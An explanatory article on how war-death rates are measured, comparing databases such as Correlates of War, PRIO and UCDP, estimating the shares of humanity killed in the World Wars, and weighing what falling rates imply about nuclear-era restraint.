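# War deaths as a share of world population, from the World Wars to the nuclear era

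## What does a war-death rate measure?

A war-death rate measures deaths from war relative to the size of a population. During the Second World War, about 400 of every 100,000 people alive died because of the war each year. In 2025, recorded deaths from wars, massacres and fights between armed groups amounted to about 3 in every 100,000 people. Historians and political scientists use these rates to compare wars decades or centuries apart. The low rates since 1945 are also the main evidence in a familiar argument that fear of nuclear war has held states back from war.

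A war-death rate divides deaths by population, and researchers have to choose which deaths and which population to count. Two careful researchers can publish shares of humanity killed in the Second World War that differ by a factor of four because one counts everyone who died of the war and the other counts only soldiers.

### Which deaths count

A *battle death* is the death of a soldier or civilian killed directly by fighting between organised parties. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group, publishes yearly counts of the dead in recent wars. Its *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) includes deaths from battlefield combat, guerrilla ambushes and the bombardment of bases, cities and villages. A family killed when a shell meant for a barracks hits the house next door is therefore counted. If a militia lines up a family and shoots them,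 UCDP counts those deaths separately as *one-sided violence*, the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or organised group. Some other databases count only soldiers.

An *indirect death* is a death from hunger, disease or lost medical care that would not have happened without the war. The UN's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024), which sets the rules for measuring conflict deaths under the UN's development goals, gives shortages of medicine and reduced farming capacity as typical causes. Deaths from starvation can be indirect or direct. They are indirect if a town starves because fighting kept farmers from their fields, but the UN's definition makes them direct if a besieging army starves the town on purpose, because starvation is then the means of killing.

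*War death* is the broad measure, covering battle deaths, indirect deaths and killings of civilians tied to the war. In *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, Lacina and Gleditsch (2005) complained that academics and journalists mix these categories and so create false impressions of trends in war. They built a dataset of battle deaths, but in a passage quoted in the *Human Security Report 2005* (2005), they write that a battle-death count does not give "a remotely adequate account of the true human costs of conflict". Researchers still use battle deaths because they can count them with some confidence for each country and year. According to the same report, nobody had global trend data on indirect deaths in 2005.

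A death certificate cannot show whether a child who died of pneumonia during a war would have survived it in peacetime. Researchers therefore estimate indirect deaths from *excess mortality*, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the war. In an imaginary province of one million people with a normal death rate of ten per thousand, 10,000 people would die in a year of peace. If a survey finds 16,000 deaths in a year of war, the excess is 6,000, and if 2,000 of those people died by violence, the other 4,000 deaths were indirect. The result depends heavily on the baseline, the assumed peacetime death rate. If that rate were eight per thousand, the same survey would imply 8,000 excess deaths, 6,000 of them indirect. War often disrupts the death registration that would resolve this uncertainty, as the UN notes.

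### Two formulas

The *annual death rate* describes a single year:

> annual death rate = (deaths in the year ÷ world population in that year) × 100,000

The *cumulative share* describes a whole war or period, and authors usually give it in per cent:

> cumulative share = (all deaths in the war or period ÷ world population at one date) × 100

The annual rate measures the average person's risk of dying in war in a given year, while the cumulative share measures total war deaths relative to world population, regardless of how long the killing lasted.

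Ranking violent events by annual share of world population killed, rather than cumulative share, can change their order. Mogensen (2021), *Is War Declining?*, a set of notes by an Oxford philosopher, compares two such rankings. By cumulative share, the psychologist Steven Pinker ranked the Second World War ninth in history, behind the Mongol conquests, the Middle Eastern slave trade and others. By annual share, the Human Security Report Project found it the deadliest event of the last thousand years. Both rankings can be right. The slave trade in Pinker's list ran from the seventh century to the nineteenth, so its cumulative share adds up the deaths of about forty generations and divides them by the number of people alive at one moment. That is a reasonable measure of the scale of a historical crime, but a poor measure of how dangerous it was to live through compared with 1942.

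### The Second World War as an example

Matthew White, whose book *Atrocities* ranks the hundred deadliest wars and mass killings on record, puts the toll of the Second World War at 66 million. His estimate uses a broad definition of war deaths. Gapminder's *Deaths in wars* contrasts it with battle-death databases, which leave out deaths from causes such as starvation. Dividing White's estimate by the 1940 world population of about 2.3 billion gives a cumulative share of 2.9 per cent, or one person in 35.

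*Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, a Cold Takes blog analysis of White's numbers, calculates an annual rate by dividing the 66 million deaths evenly among the seven calendar years from 1939 to 1945. That gives 9.4 million deaths a year, or about 410 per 100,000 people. The deaths were not evenly spread, so the rate in the worst years must have been higher.

Now keep the war and change the deaths. Correlates of War, an academic database of wars since 1816, has 16,634,907 battle deaths for the same conflict, a figure that Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, uses as the top of the scale. The compilers count only combatants. The cumulative share drops to 0.7 per cent and the annual rate to about 103 per 100,000. (Nobody should take the last digits seriously. The *Human Security Report 2005* has three to four million battle deaths a year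 for this war, noticeably more than the Correlates of War total implies.)

The length of the period measured matters as much as the choice of which deaths to count. Cold Takes also calculates a rate for the whole twentieth century, 81 deaths from wars and atrocities per 100,000 people per year, and attributes a third of it to the Second World War. That puts the war's death rate at roughly 27 per 100,000 per year when averaged over a hundred years, compared with 410 when averaged over seven.

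For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports about 244,600 people killed in organised violence. Around 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence and 14,500 in fighting between non-government groups. That leaves about 153,600 battle deaths in *state-based conflicts*, those with a government on at least one side. World population was about 8.2 billion.

| What the figure counts | Deaths | World population | Cumulative share | Per 100,000 a year |
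|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, all war deaths (White) | 66 million | 2.3 billion | 2.9% | 410 |
| Second World War, soldiers only (Correlates of War) | 16.6 million | 2.3 billion | 0.7% | 103 |
| 2025, all recorded organised violence (UCDP) | 244,600 | 8.2 billion | 0.003% | 3.0 |
| 2025, battle deaths in state-based conflicts (UCDP) | about 153,600 | 8.2 billion | 0.002% | 1.9 |

White and UCDP count different deaths, so dividing 410 by 3 doesn't show that war has become some 137 times less deadly. The annual rates account for White's 66 million covering seven years and UCDP's 244,600 covering one, but not for the difference in which deaths are counted. White includes people who starved or died of disease. UCDP leaves them out, so a Sudanese child who died of hunger in 2025 because of the war is not included in the 244,600. The methods also differ, since White's figure is an estimate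 of a whole toll made decades afterwards, while UCDP adds up reported incidents and generally takes the lower number when equally reliable reports disagree. Pettersson warns that the true toll may exceed even the programme's high estimate.

If hunger and disease had killed four people in 2025 for every one in the UCDP count, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the rate would be 15 per 100,000, and the 1940s rate would be 27 times the 2025 rate instead of 137 times. Dividing the older narrow count, 103, by the recent one, 1.9, gives a ratio of about 55. But these two counts don't match either, because the older one leaves out civilians and, according to Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths*, includes soldiers who died of disease or starvation. The size of the drop since the early 1940s is therefore quite uncertain, but there was a drop,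 since 2025 would have needed about 34 million deaths to equal White's rate.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. The UN also publishes conflict deaths "per 100,000 population", but it divides by the number of people living in the places at war, which gives a far higher rate than dividing by world population. Other researchers divide by the pre-war population of the countries that fought. Mogensen reports that the Second World War ranks below the 1930s Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay on that measure, although the Chaco War killed only a tiny share of the world's population. The rates in the table all use world population.

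### Frequency, size and individual risk

The annual death rate is the number of wars under way, times the average number of people each one kills that year, divided by world population. Any of these three numbers can change without the others. If wars become half as common and twice as deadly, the rate stays the same even though warfare has changed a great deal.

The annual death rate directly measures *individual risk*, the chance that a person picked at random from the whole world will die in war in a given year. It does not directly measure the frequency or size of wars. *Frequency* is how often wars start. Our World in Data's *How different measures capture how common and deadly conflicts are* (2023) recommends measuring it by counting new conflicts, because governments have more control over whether they start a war than over how long it lasts. A count of ongoing conflicts also goes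 up when wars last longer. *Size* is the number of people a war kills. Among the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that Clauset examines, the smallest has 1,000 battle deaths and the largest over 16 million.

A year can have many conflicts but relatively few deaths per conflict, as 2025 did. Uppsala University counted 65 state-based conflicts that year, the most since its series began in 1946, and they killed about 2,400 people each on average. The *Human Security Report 2005* puts the average for 1950 at more than 38,000. The war between Russia and Ukraine raised the 2025 average considerably. It accounted for 94,700 deaths, while the other 64 conflicts averaged around 900.

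Population growth also lowers the rate, even if wars kill as many people as before. A war that killed 66 million people today would have a cumulative share of 0.8 per cent instead of 2.9. Partly for this reason, Clauset, a computer scientist, works with absolute numbers. He argues that dividing by world population assumes that every additional person contributes equally to the violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. He finds little evidence that wars grow in step with population.

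How damaging this is depends on what one wants to know. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whom Mogensen quotes, distinguished people who want to know how bad war is as a worldwide public-health problem from those who, like him, want to understand war as organised human behaviour. Dividing by population is right for the public-health question. But the argument about nuclear weapons concerns behaviour, specifically whether governments start fewer wars and stop them sooner. A falling death rate is only indirect evidence about that, because the rate can fall while governments behave just as they did before.

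### Two meanings of nuclear-era restraint

*Nuclear-era restraint* can refer to the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, or to the claim that fear of nuclear weapons has kept other wars fewer or smaller than they would have been. Death rates have no bearing on the record of non-use, which would stand even if conventional wars had killed another fifty million people. They do bear on the claim about other wars, which rests on *nuclear deterrence*, the prevention of an attack by the threat of nuclear retaliation. That claim could be false even though no state has used the weapons again, because governments might still fight each other with conventional weapons.

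Much of the claim's appeal comes from the *Long Peace*, the absence since 1945 of direct large-scale war between *great powers* (the few states with the strongest armed forces of their time). Some authors start the Long Peace after the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. But a world death rate covers people in every state, including the millions who have died in civil wars that no great power fought in.

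An argument that nuclear weapons reduced the rate of war deaths has to show three things: that the rate fell after 1945, that the fall was more than chance, and that nuclear weapons caused it. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, say the rate fell significantly, whereas earlier authors had read the Correlates of War data as showing a roughly constant risk since 1816. Chance is hard to rule out because a few enormous wars account for most battle deaths, so a long run of years without one may be luck. Clauset argues that the record of wars between states up to 2003 is too short to exclude this possibility. The cause is also hard to establish, because the same decades brought the United Nations, the end of the European colonial empires, more trade and more democracies. Even an accurate death rate cannot by itself separate the effect of nuclear weapons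 from the effect of any of these.

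## Who counts war deaths, and how?

No database covers the world's war deaths from 1914 to the present under one set of rules, so anyone plotting the whole period has to combine sources. Most of the figures in the debate about nuclear weapons come from four databases and one series of printed reports.

### The main sources

Correlates of War, which counts only soldiers' deaths, has the highest threshold: it includes a conflict only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. It also counts soldiers who died later of wounds or disease. Our World in Data's *Notes on five sources of the world conflict death rate since 1989* (2018) quotes the project's reasons. Disease can kill far more soldiers than the enemy does, and few records distinguish a man who died of a bullet wound from one who died of "the virus that swept through the army hospital".

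The compilers leave out civilians because their deaths are hard to identify and, as Our World in Data notes, have become more common, so including them would upset comparisons over time. But if civilians make up a larger share of the dead than they used to, counting only soldiers also distorts the trend, because that count will fall faster than the number of people war kills.

Correlates of War gives a single figure for each war, without a range. Where the sources report only casualties, meaning dead and wounded together, its compilers sometimes estimate the dead. Up to 1919, they count a country as a state only if Britain and France recognised it diplomatically, so a European army's war against an unrecognised African kingdom doesn't count as a war between states. This classification matters because the categories can't simply be added up. Lacina and colleagues warn that the project's death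 figures for wars between states, civil wars and colonial wars are not comparable with one another.

The political scientist Peter Brecke starts his Conflict Catalog in 1400 because the evidence for much of the world gets sharply worse before then. DataHub's *War and Peace* lists 3,708 conflicts in the catalog. A conflict qualifies if it caused at least 32 deaths in a year. Brecke aims to count soldiers, civilians, and people who died of hunger or disease, but his totals depend on the historians he drew on. He writes that the totals, "I am sure, vary significantly" in how far they include disease and starvation. He also calls the catalog unfinished and, according to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run*, could imagine it growing by 20 per cent or more. The gaps are worst for the distant past and for wars outside Europe.

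Ruth Leger Sivard's *World Military and Social Expenditures* was a series of reports published from 1974 to 1996, and some of these reports included tables of "war and war-related deaths". The tables stop in 1995 and give no margin of error. They still matter mainly because American defence officials used them, along with Brecke's catalog, in charts to credit nuclear weapons with a fall in war deaths. In *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era*, Ice, Scouras and Toton (2022) checked those charts against both sources. They found large discrepancies between the databases, which they could explain by differences in definition and verification, but they could not tell which database was the most accurate.

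Lacina and Gleditsch's battle-death data, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) publishes, run from 1946 to 2008 and cover state-based conflicts that killed at least 25 people in the year. For each conflict and year there is a low and a high estimate and, where the evidence allows, a best one. PRIO has no plans to extend the series past 2008. (An early version reached back to 1900, using the Correlates of War list of wars.)

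UCDP, the Uppsala programme, is the only one of these sources that still publishes new figures every year. Its list of conflicts begins in 1946, but it counts deaths only from 1989. The threshold for inclusion is again 25 deaths in a year.

| Database | Years | Threshold | Whose deaths | Form of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 1816 to between 2007 and 2014, depending on the type of war | 1,000 battle deaths in a year | Soldiers, including deaths from disease and starvation | One figure per war |
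| Conflict Catalog | 1400–2000 | 32 deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians, with hunger and disease where the historians included them | One total per conflict |
| PRIO | 1946–2008 | 25 battle deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians killed in fighting that involved a government | Low, high and often best, per year |
| UCDP | 1989–2025 | 25 deaths in a year | Soldiers and civilians killed in fighting or in one-sided violence | Low, best and high, per event |

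Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because their compilers borrow from each other. Brecke used Correlates of War, PRIO used UCDP, and several teams relied on the same few encyclopedias of war. Up to 2003, a series from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American health-statistics centre, is almost identical to UCDP's. Project Mars, a newer database of conventional wars since 1800, also uses Correlates of War and UCDP. But its directors split more than a hundred researchers into adversarial teams and had them search at least ten good sources for each death toll.

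### From a news report to a UCDP figure

UCDP's coders start with global newswires, then use what they find to search local and specialised sources: translated local news from the BBC's monitoring service, reports by aid organisations and the UN, books, and posts on Twitter and Telegram. From these they list *events*, single incidents of deadly violence that they try to trace to a particular village and day. Each event gets a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths, and software adds these up into yearly totals for each conflict.

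Suppose a rebellion has three clashes in a year. For the first, a newswire reports 12 dead and a local paper reports 20. If the coders can't tell which is more reliable, they use 12 as the best estimate and 20 as the high estimate. For the second, every report gives 9 dead. For the third, a trustworthy field report gives 7 dead and a less trustworthy but still reasonable government statement gives 3, so the best estimate is 7 and the low estimate is 3.

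| Clash | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Second clash | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Third clash | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Year's total | 24 | 28 | 36 |

The rebellion enters the data with 28 battle deaths because UCDP applies its threshold of 25 to the best estimate. If the coders had trusted the government statement instead, the best estimate would have been 24, and UCDP would have excluded the conflict and all its deaths for that year. This rule has little effect on the world death total, since a conflict just under the threshold adds very few deaths, but it has more effect on the number of conflicts counted.

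The definitions exclude some killings, even well-reported ones. A rebel group must have announced a name and political goals before its fight with a government can count as a state-based conflict. One-sided violence excludes extrajudicial killings in custody. Our World in Data's *Counting world conflict deaths* points out that the data also exclude attacks by lone individuals, but include the September 11 attacks because an organised group carried them out.

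The low and high estimates describe only the disagreement among the reports that the coders found, so they are not a margin of error. An event that nobody reported has no low, best or high estimate. Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, tried to measure the real uncertainty by surveying UCDP's own coders. They gave the coders nineteen possible death counts for an event, from 0 to 100,000, and for each one asked how likely it was that the true number lay within various intervals. From the answers they calculated a range of plausible tolls for any figure in the data. They conclude that UCDP tends to underestimate deaths and that their own ranges are more realistic than its published ones. The coders know the sources better than anyone, but the survey measured their judgement and did not include a new count of deaths on the ground.

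### The 1991 Gulf War in two databases

PRIO and UCDP define a battle death in nearly the same way, but their estimates for the Gulf War differ. *First Things First* (Gohdes and Price, 2013) quotes PRIO's best estimate for 1991 as 28,245 battle deaths, with a low of 1,545 and a high of 43,245. The Polynational War Memorial's *First Gulf War*, an online list that reproduces UCDP data from the mid-2010s, gives 22,848 battle deaths for 1990 and 1991 together, with a range from 22,805 to 27,261. It lists another 1,098 deaths from one-sided violence.

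The best estimates differ by about a fifth, a fairly small gap for a war in which one side had little interest in publishing its losses. The ranges differ much more, with PRIO's high estimate 28 times its low one and UCDP's only 1.2 times. UCDP's best estimate falls well within PRIO's range, but PRIO's best estimate is above UCDP's high one. With a world population of about 5.4 billion, PRIO's best estimate gives an annual death rate of roughly 0.5 per 100,000, and UCDP's gives roughly 0.4. PRIO's low and high estimates give rates of 0.03 and 0.8.

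The two teams' methods explain part of the difference. The Human Security Report Project contrasts summary estimates with incident counting. Lacina and Gleditsch looked for the best available figure for a whole war or year, while UCDP adds up incidents. *Estimating War Deaths* (Spagat, Mack and colleagues, 2009) lists the kinds of source Lacina and Gleditsch preferred, in rough order: peer-reviewed studies that combine many sources, work by epidemiologists and demographers, military histories, other books, and the news digest *Keesing's Record of World Events*. A historian's total can include deaths that no reporter saw, but it can also repeat a bad guess. For years the usual figure for the war in Bosnia was about 200,000 dead, until investigators went through all the available sources and arrived at half that.

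The other databases would differ on the Gulf War because they count different deaths. Correlates of War leaves out every civilian killed in the bombing, while Brecke tries to include Iraqis who died of hunger or disease because of the war. *Counting world conflict deaths* compares five series since 1989, and the highest figure for a given year is typically well over double the lowest. The gap is much wider in 1994 because the Rwandan genocide was one-sided violence. It produces a huge spike in the series that include such killings, but none in Correlates of War or in UCDP's count of state-based conflicts.

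### What happens when series are joined

Our World in Data's chart of battle deaths since 1946, *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region*, combines two datasets, using PRIO's figures up to 1988 and UCDP's from 1989. PRIO asks people who use both to state that the datasets are separate, though closely related, and that their coding practices may differ. If the Gulf War is typical, switching from PRIO to UCDP lowers the curve by about a fifth even if the actual number of deaths stays the same. One war is weak evidence for that, but the datasets overlap from 1989 to 2008, so researchers can compare them year by year before treating a change between 1988 and 1989 as real.

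A second choice has the opposite effect, making the decades before 1989 look less deadly than they were and the fall since then look smaller. Where PRIO has no best estimate of deaths, Our World in Data uses the low one. Gohdes and Price found that the best estimate is missing for 771 of PRIO's 1,957 *conflict-years* (each a single conflict in a single year), or 39 per cent. For those years the compilers knew only whether a conflict had killed 25 to 999 people or 1,000 to 9,999, and they entered the ends of that range as the low and high estimates. A conflict that killed 900 people in 1965 can therefore appear in the chart with 25 deaths.

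Brecke's catalog needs rougher treatment because he could not find a death toll for many of his conflicts. Our World in Data assigns each of those conflicts 32 deaths, the minimum for inclusion. A seventeenth-century rising that killed 5,000 people but left no recorded toll would count as 32 deaths. Since records are poorest for early centuries and for places outside Europe, this rule biases estimates for the distant past downwards, as do the wars that the catalog misses altogether. The missing tolls therefore don't inflate the evidence for the claim that the past was far more violent than the present.

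Brecke and Correlates of War also give totals for whole wars rather than for each year, so Our World in Data spreads each toll evenly over the years of the war. In its 2018 notes it counted part of a year as a full one, so a war that ran from December 1950 to January 1952 would have a third of its deaths assigned to each of three years, although twelve of its fourteen months fell in 1951. Spreading keeps the total the same but lowers the count in the worst years and raises it in the mild ones, so the peaks in the older series are too flat. UCDP dates its events to the day where it can, so a single deadly year such as 2022 stands out more sharply in its data than an equally deadly year would in Brecke's.

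Ice and colleagues considered using UCDP data to extend their long series to the present, but decided that combining databases would add new flaws and inconsistencies, so their curves stop in the late 1990s. That choice is more rigorous, but it leaves out the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine. For a question about the whole nuclear era, a joined series with a visible break at 1989 seems better than one that is thirty years out of date.

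### Household surveys against PRIO

All the databases depend on somebody having recorded a death. In *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia*, Obermeyer, Murray and Gakidou (2008) tried to avoid this dependence by using what families remembered. The World Health Organization ran health surveys in 70 countries in 2002 and 2003. In 45 of them, interviewers asked one adult per household about siblings who had died, including whether they had died of war injuries. Obermeyer and colleagues used the 13 countries where respondents reported more than five deaths from war injuries within a ten-year period.

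A survey is less likely to reach families that lost many members. If four of five siblings died, only one can be interviewed, while a family with all five alive has five potential respondents. Obermeyer and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each family by its original number of siblings divided by the number still living. They also corrected for the age of respondents, since few people are old enough to report on siblings who died half a century ago. They then calculated war's share of all sibling deaths for each country and decade, and multiplied it by the UN's estimate of total deaths in that country and decade.

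The survey estimate was 5.4 million violent war deaths in the 13 countries between 1955 and 2002, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.0 to 8.7 million. On average, the survey estimate for a country was three times PRIO's figure. For Bangladesh it was 269,000 against PRIO's 58,000, and for Zimbabwe nearly 130,000 against 28,000. In Burma and Congo-Brazzaville the survey estimate was a little lower than PRIO's. Obermeyer and colleagues used the relation between the two sets of figures to correct PRIO's numbers for the whole world. This raised the toll for 1985 to 1994 from 137,000 to 378,000 deaths a year, and the corrected figures no longer showed a decline in war deaths.

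These estimates are based on small samples. Vietnam accounts for 3.8 million of the 5.4 million deaths, and the estimate for Vietnam is based on 290 war deaths that respondents there reported.

Spagat and colleagues, who included a researcher from Uppsala and two from the Human Security Report Project, replied the following year. Their first target was the factor of three. It is the plain average of 13 national ratios, so Georgia, with a ratio of 12 and 0.6 per cent of the deaths, weighs as much as Vietnam. Other ways of calculating it bring the number down:

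| Method | Survey estimate divided by PRIO figure |
|---|---|
| Average of the 13 countries | 3.0 |
| The same without Georgia | 2.2 |
| Median country | 2.1 |
| All deaths added together | 1.9 |
| Added together, after adjusting for deaths outside PRIO's definition | 1.2 |

The last row adjusts PRIO's total for deaths that it leaves out but survey respondents may have reported. A Bangladeshi who lost a brother in a massacre would presumably have reported a war death, but PRIO excludes massacres and fights between non-government groups. In UCDP's data for 2002 to 2006, those two categories together came to 55 per cent of the state-based toll, so Spagat and colleagues raised PRIO's total by that percentage, from 2.8 to 4.3 million. They admit that nobody knows whether the percentage holds for earlier decades, which makes the 1.2 an illustration rather than a finding. The selection of countries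 also favours a high ratio, because it excludes twenty-one countries that had battle deaths in PRIO's data but too few in the surveys to qualify. The survey estimates for those countries would be expected to be low.

The argument about the trend turns on a single number. Obermeyer and colleagues corrected each war with this formula:

> estimated war deaths = 27,380 + 1.81 × PRIO's figure

The formula changes the trend because it adds 27,380 deaths to every war; multiplying by 1.81 alone would raise all decades in proportion. Suppose PRIO records a million battle deaths across ten wars in one decade and 200,000 across forty small wars in a later decade, a fall of 80 per cent. The corrected totals would be about 2.1 and 1.5 million, a fall of 30 per cent. The formula also turns a conflict with 500 recorded battle deaths into one with more than 28,000. However, the added constant has a standard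 error of 23,118, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and without it the survey data give no reason to doubt PRIO's trend.

Obermeyer and colleagues also limited their comparison to 1955–1994, which leaves out the Korean War and the steep fall in battle deaths after 1994 (the count for 2002 was 22 per cent of the count for 1994). They note that survey deaths and PRIO deaths follow similar paths over time for the 13 countries combined. Spagat and colleagues therefore have a much stronger case about the trend. The surveys still leave a real possibility that PRIO's totals miss a large share of violent deaths, perhaps half, but the confidence interval is too wide to settle the matter.

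### Can PRIO's figures show a trend?

Gohdes and Price instead questioned whether PRIO's figures are good enough to reveal any trend. Both worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which specialises in estimating deaths from incomplete records. They found that PRIO has no year-specific figure for 54 per cent of its conflict-years, and for at least 60 per cent of those before 1975. For the Cambodian civil war from 1980 to 1986, PRIO divides a single estimate of 48,800 deaths equally among the seven years. For El Salvador, the compilers had a total for the war but yearly figures only for government losses, so they used those losses to guess how the total was distributed over the years.

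The gap between low and high estimates troubled Gohdes and Price more. Their averages imply a total for the dataset of about 4.5 million battle deaths on the low estimates and 19.7 million on the high ones. They regard the low and high figures as equally probable, since neither comes from a statistical procedure. They point out that someone could make battle deaths appear to rise by using the low figures before 1980 and the high ones for recent years.

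Gohdes and Price then repeated the regression from *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, in which Lacina and colleagues had found a significant fall. A straight line fitted to the yearly death rates fell by about 0.2 deaths per 100,000 each year. When Gohdes and Price added a variable marking the years 1946 to 1950, the slope shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. To test the effect of uncertain data, they made 1,000 versions of the dataset, choosing the low, best or high estimate at random for every conflict-year, and fitted a line to each for 1951 to 1997. In 79 per cent of the versions, the slope was not significant at the 5 per cent level. They concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the risk of dying in battle rose, fell or stayed the same.

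That goes further than their own results. With the late 1940s treated separately, the slope was still negative and lay 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average slope across the 1,000 random versions was also negative and four times as large as its standard deviation, so hardly any version can have shown a rise. The results suggest that the death rate dropped steeply after the first postwar years and then declined slowly, but too unevenly for a straight line to establish the later decline.

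Lacina and Gleditsch (2013), in *The Waning of War is Real*, replied that measurement error could explain the trend only under very strong assumptions. They seem right. Spreading Cambodia's deaths evenly over seven years shifts them only within those years, so it can do little to change a fifty-year trend. Random errors can blur a trend but don't usually create one. A false decline would require historians to have overstated the death tolls of early wars, or observers to have missed a growing share of the deaths in later ones. The second is possible where governments keep reporters out, as Sri Lanka's did in 2009. But Spagat and colleagues note that the internet has made deaths much easier to find, and better reporting should raise recent counts.

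## What share of humanity died in the World Wars?

The First World War killed about one person in every 90 then alive, and the Second about one in 35. People who argue that war has become less deadly since 1945 measure the decline from these peaks, so any error in the wartime figures also affects the size of the decline. Historians compile the totals from army records, censuses and estimates of famine deaths, and the most reliable of these records cover only soldiers.

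### The First World War

Armies kept figures on their men mainly to know how many could still fight. In 1914-1918-online's *War Losses* (2014), the French historian Antoine Prost reworked these figures army by army and reached 10.06 million military dead in the First World War, compared with 9.2 to 9.5 million in three earlier totals. He added, for example, some 182,000 Russian prisoners who died in captivity, but left out more than 38,000 American soldiers who died of illness before crossing the Atlantic. Whether to count deaths from disease matters most for the Ottoman army, where disease killed 467,000 of the 772,000 dead.

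No office anywhere registered civilians' war-related deaths, so there were no records to rework. Prost reproduces three sets of estimates and trusts none of them. Those for France are 40,000, 300,000 and 600,000, and he finds the two larger ones implausible because the country kept its people supplied with food and medical care. The lowest figures for each country add up to 5.8 million civilian dead, and the highest to 11 million. The Ottoman Empire accounts for 2.2 million of the difference.

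Many of the Ottoman dead were victims of the Armenian genocide, in which Prost says "one or more million" people died. The Ottoman government carried out much of the genocide by driving Armenians into the desert, where they died of hunger and thirst, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914-1945*. Because the starvation was deliberate, these are direct deaths under the UN definition, but a count of soldiers leaves them out. Prost also cites an estimate that at least 1.5 million other Ottoman civilians died from famine or malnutrition, though he suspects that such figures are exaggerated.

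The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks the usual civilian totals are too low. In *The Hidden Victims* (2024), he starts from a reputable older estimate of 9 million combatants and 9.7 million civilians for the First World War, and argues that the two World Wars together killed about 65 million civilians. His publisher's summary doesn't divide the 65 million between the wars. But in a separate paper on influenza, he writes that 3.5 to 4 million more deaths would add at least a quarter to his new civilian estimate for the First World War, so that estimate can be no more than 14 to 16 million. Some of those deaths may belong to a different war. According to the Irish Times review of the book (2024), famine is the largest single cause of death if Soviet deaths from 1918 to 1922 are included, and many of those came after the armistice.

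### The 1918 influenza

Whether to include deaths from the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 affects the First World War's estimated toll far more than any other counting decision. The pandemic killed more people than the fighting did. *H1N1 and WW1* (Ó Gráda 2024) lists 30 to 35 million deaths country by country, while other estimates range from 17 million to 100 million. Adding 30 million deaths to a war toll of 20 million would raise the toll from 1.1 to 2.8 per cent of the world's population, about the same share as died in the Second World War.

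Prost counts soldiers who died of influenza as war deaths, because life in the trenches had weakened them, but he does not count civilians who died of it. He points out that the disease killed more than half a million people in the United States, far from any front, and argues that civilians in the warring countries would have caught it anyway.

Ó Gráda replies that the war helped spread the virus. A British warship brought it to Freetown, Sierra Leone, in August 1918, and about 4 per cent of the local population died. Troopships that had stopped there took it to Cape Town, where soldiers boarded trains for home and spread it along the railway. The war also hindered precautions. Arthur Newsholme, Britain's most senior public health official, wrote advice for the public in July 1918, but it was not distributed, and he later explained that the country's duty had been to "carry on".

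This is good evidence that the war sped up the pandemic and made it worse, but not that most of the victims would have lived in peacetime. A virus this contagious would probably have crossed the oceans on merchant ships even without the war. Ó Gráda supposes, as "pure speculation", that the war increased influenza deaths by a tenth, and arrives at 3.5 to 4 million (a tenth of his own total would be nearer 3 million). It is defensible to count a few million influenza deaths as war deaths, but not all of them. The totals below leave out civilian influenza deaths as far as the sources allow, though some older estimates of civilian deaths already include a portion of them.

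### Soviet losses

The Soviet Union's death toll, the largest of any country in the Second World War, is one of the better documented, though documenting it took 45 years. Stalin announced 7 million dead, and Khrushchev later said 20 million. Harrison (2017), in *Counting the Soviet Union's War Dead*, describes both as convenient round numbers. Under Gorbachev, the demographers Andreev, Darskii and Khar'kova worked out the toll by comparing the prewar population with the survivors.

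The estimate of Soviet deaths starts with the 1939 census count of 170.6 million people and subtracts 2.1 million for errors and fabrication. It then adds 20.3 million for territory that the Soviet Union annexed and 7.9 million for natural growth up to the middle of 1941, which gives 196.7 million people alive when Germany invaded. Its figure for normal deaths is based on the 1940 death rate of each age group.

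| Millions of people | Born before the invasion | Born during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Alive in mid-1941, or born later | 196.7 | 16.4 |
| Still alive at the end of 1945 | 159.5 | 11.0 |
| Died | 37.2 | 5.4 |
| Normal deaths | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| Excess deaths | 25.3 | 1.3 |

The two results in the bottom row add up to 26.6 million, or about one in eight of the pre-war population.

The advantage of this method is that a larger toll requires a larger population in 1941, more wartime births, fewer survivors or fewer normal deaths. In 2017 a Russian researcher, Igor' Ivlev, proposed a toll of 42 million. Harrison traced more than half of the increase to Ivlev's overestimate of the pre-war population, which came partly from counting 5.1 million soldiers twice.

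The Russian historian Viktor Zemskov put the toll much lower, at 16 million, in work presented by Orton (2025) in *A Note on Viktor Zemskov's Estimate of Soviet Fatalities*. Zemskov objected that the demographers had relied on a dubious census and had counted natural deaths and emigrants as war losses. The objection about emigrants is reasonable in principle, but the demographers seem to have accounted for it. Officially, the annexed territories had 23 million people, but Harrison reports that two specialists think the demographers used 20.3 million to allow for people who later left.

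The historian Michael Haynes argued, by contrast, that the method undercounts the people the war killed. Harrison (2003) explains in *Counting Soviet Deaths in the Great Patriotic War* that subtracting normal deaths assumes the war killed nobody who would have died in those years anyway. If a shell killed an old woman in 1942 who would have died of heart disease in 1944, the method treats her death as a normal one. So 26.6 million is a minimum for the number of people the war killed, although it remains the right figure for excess mortality.

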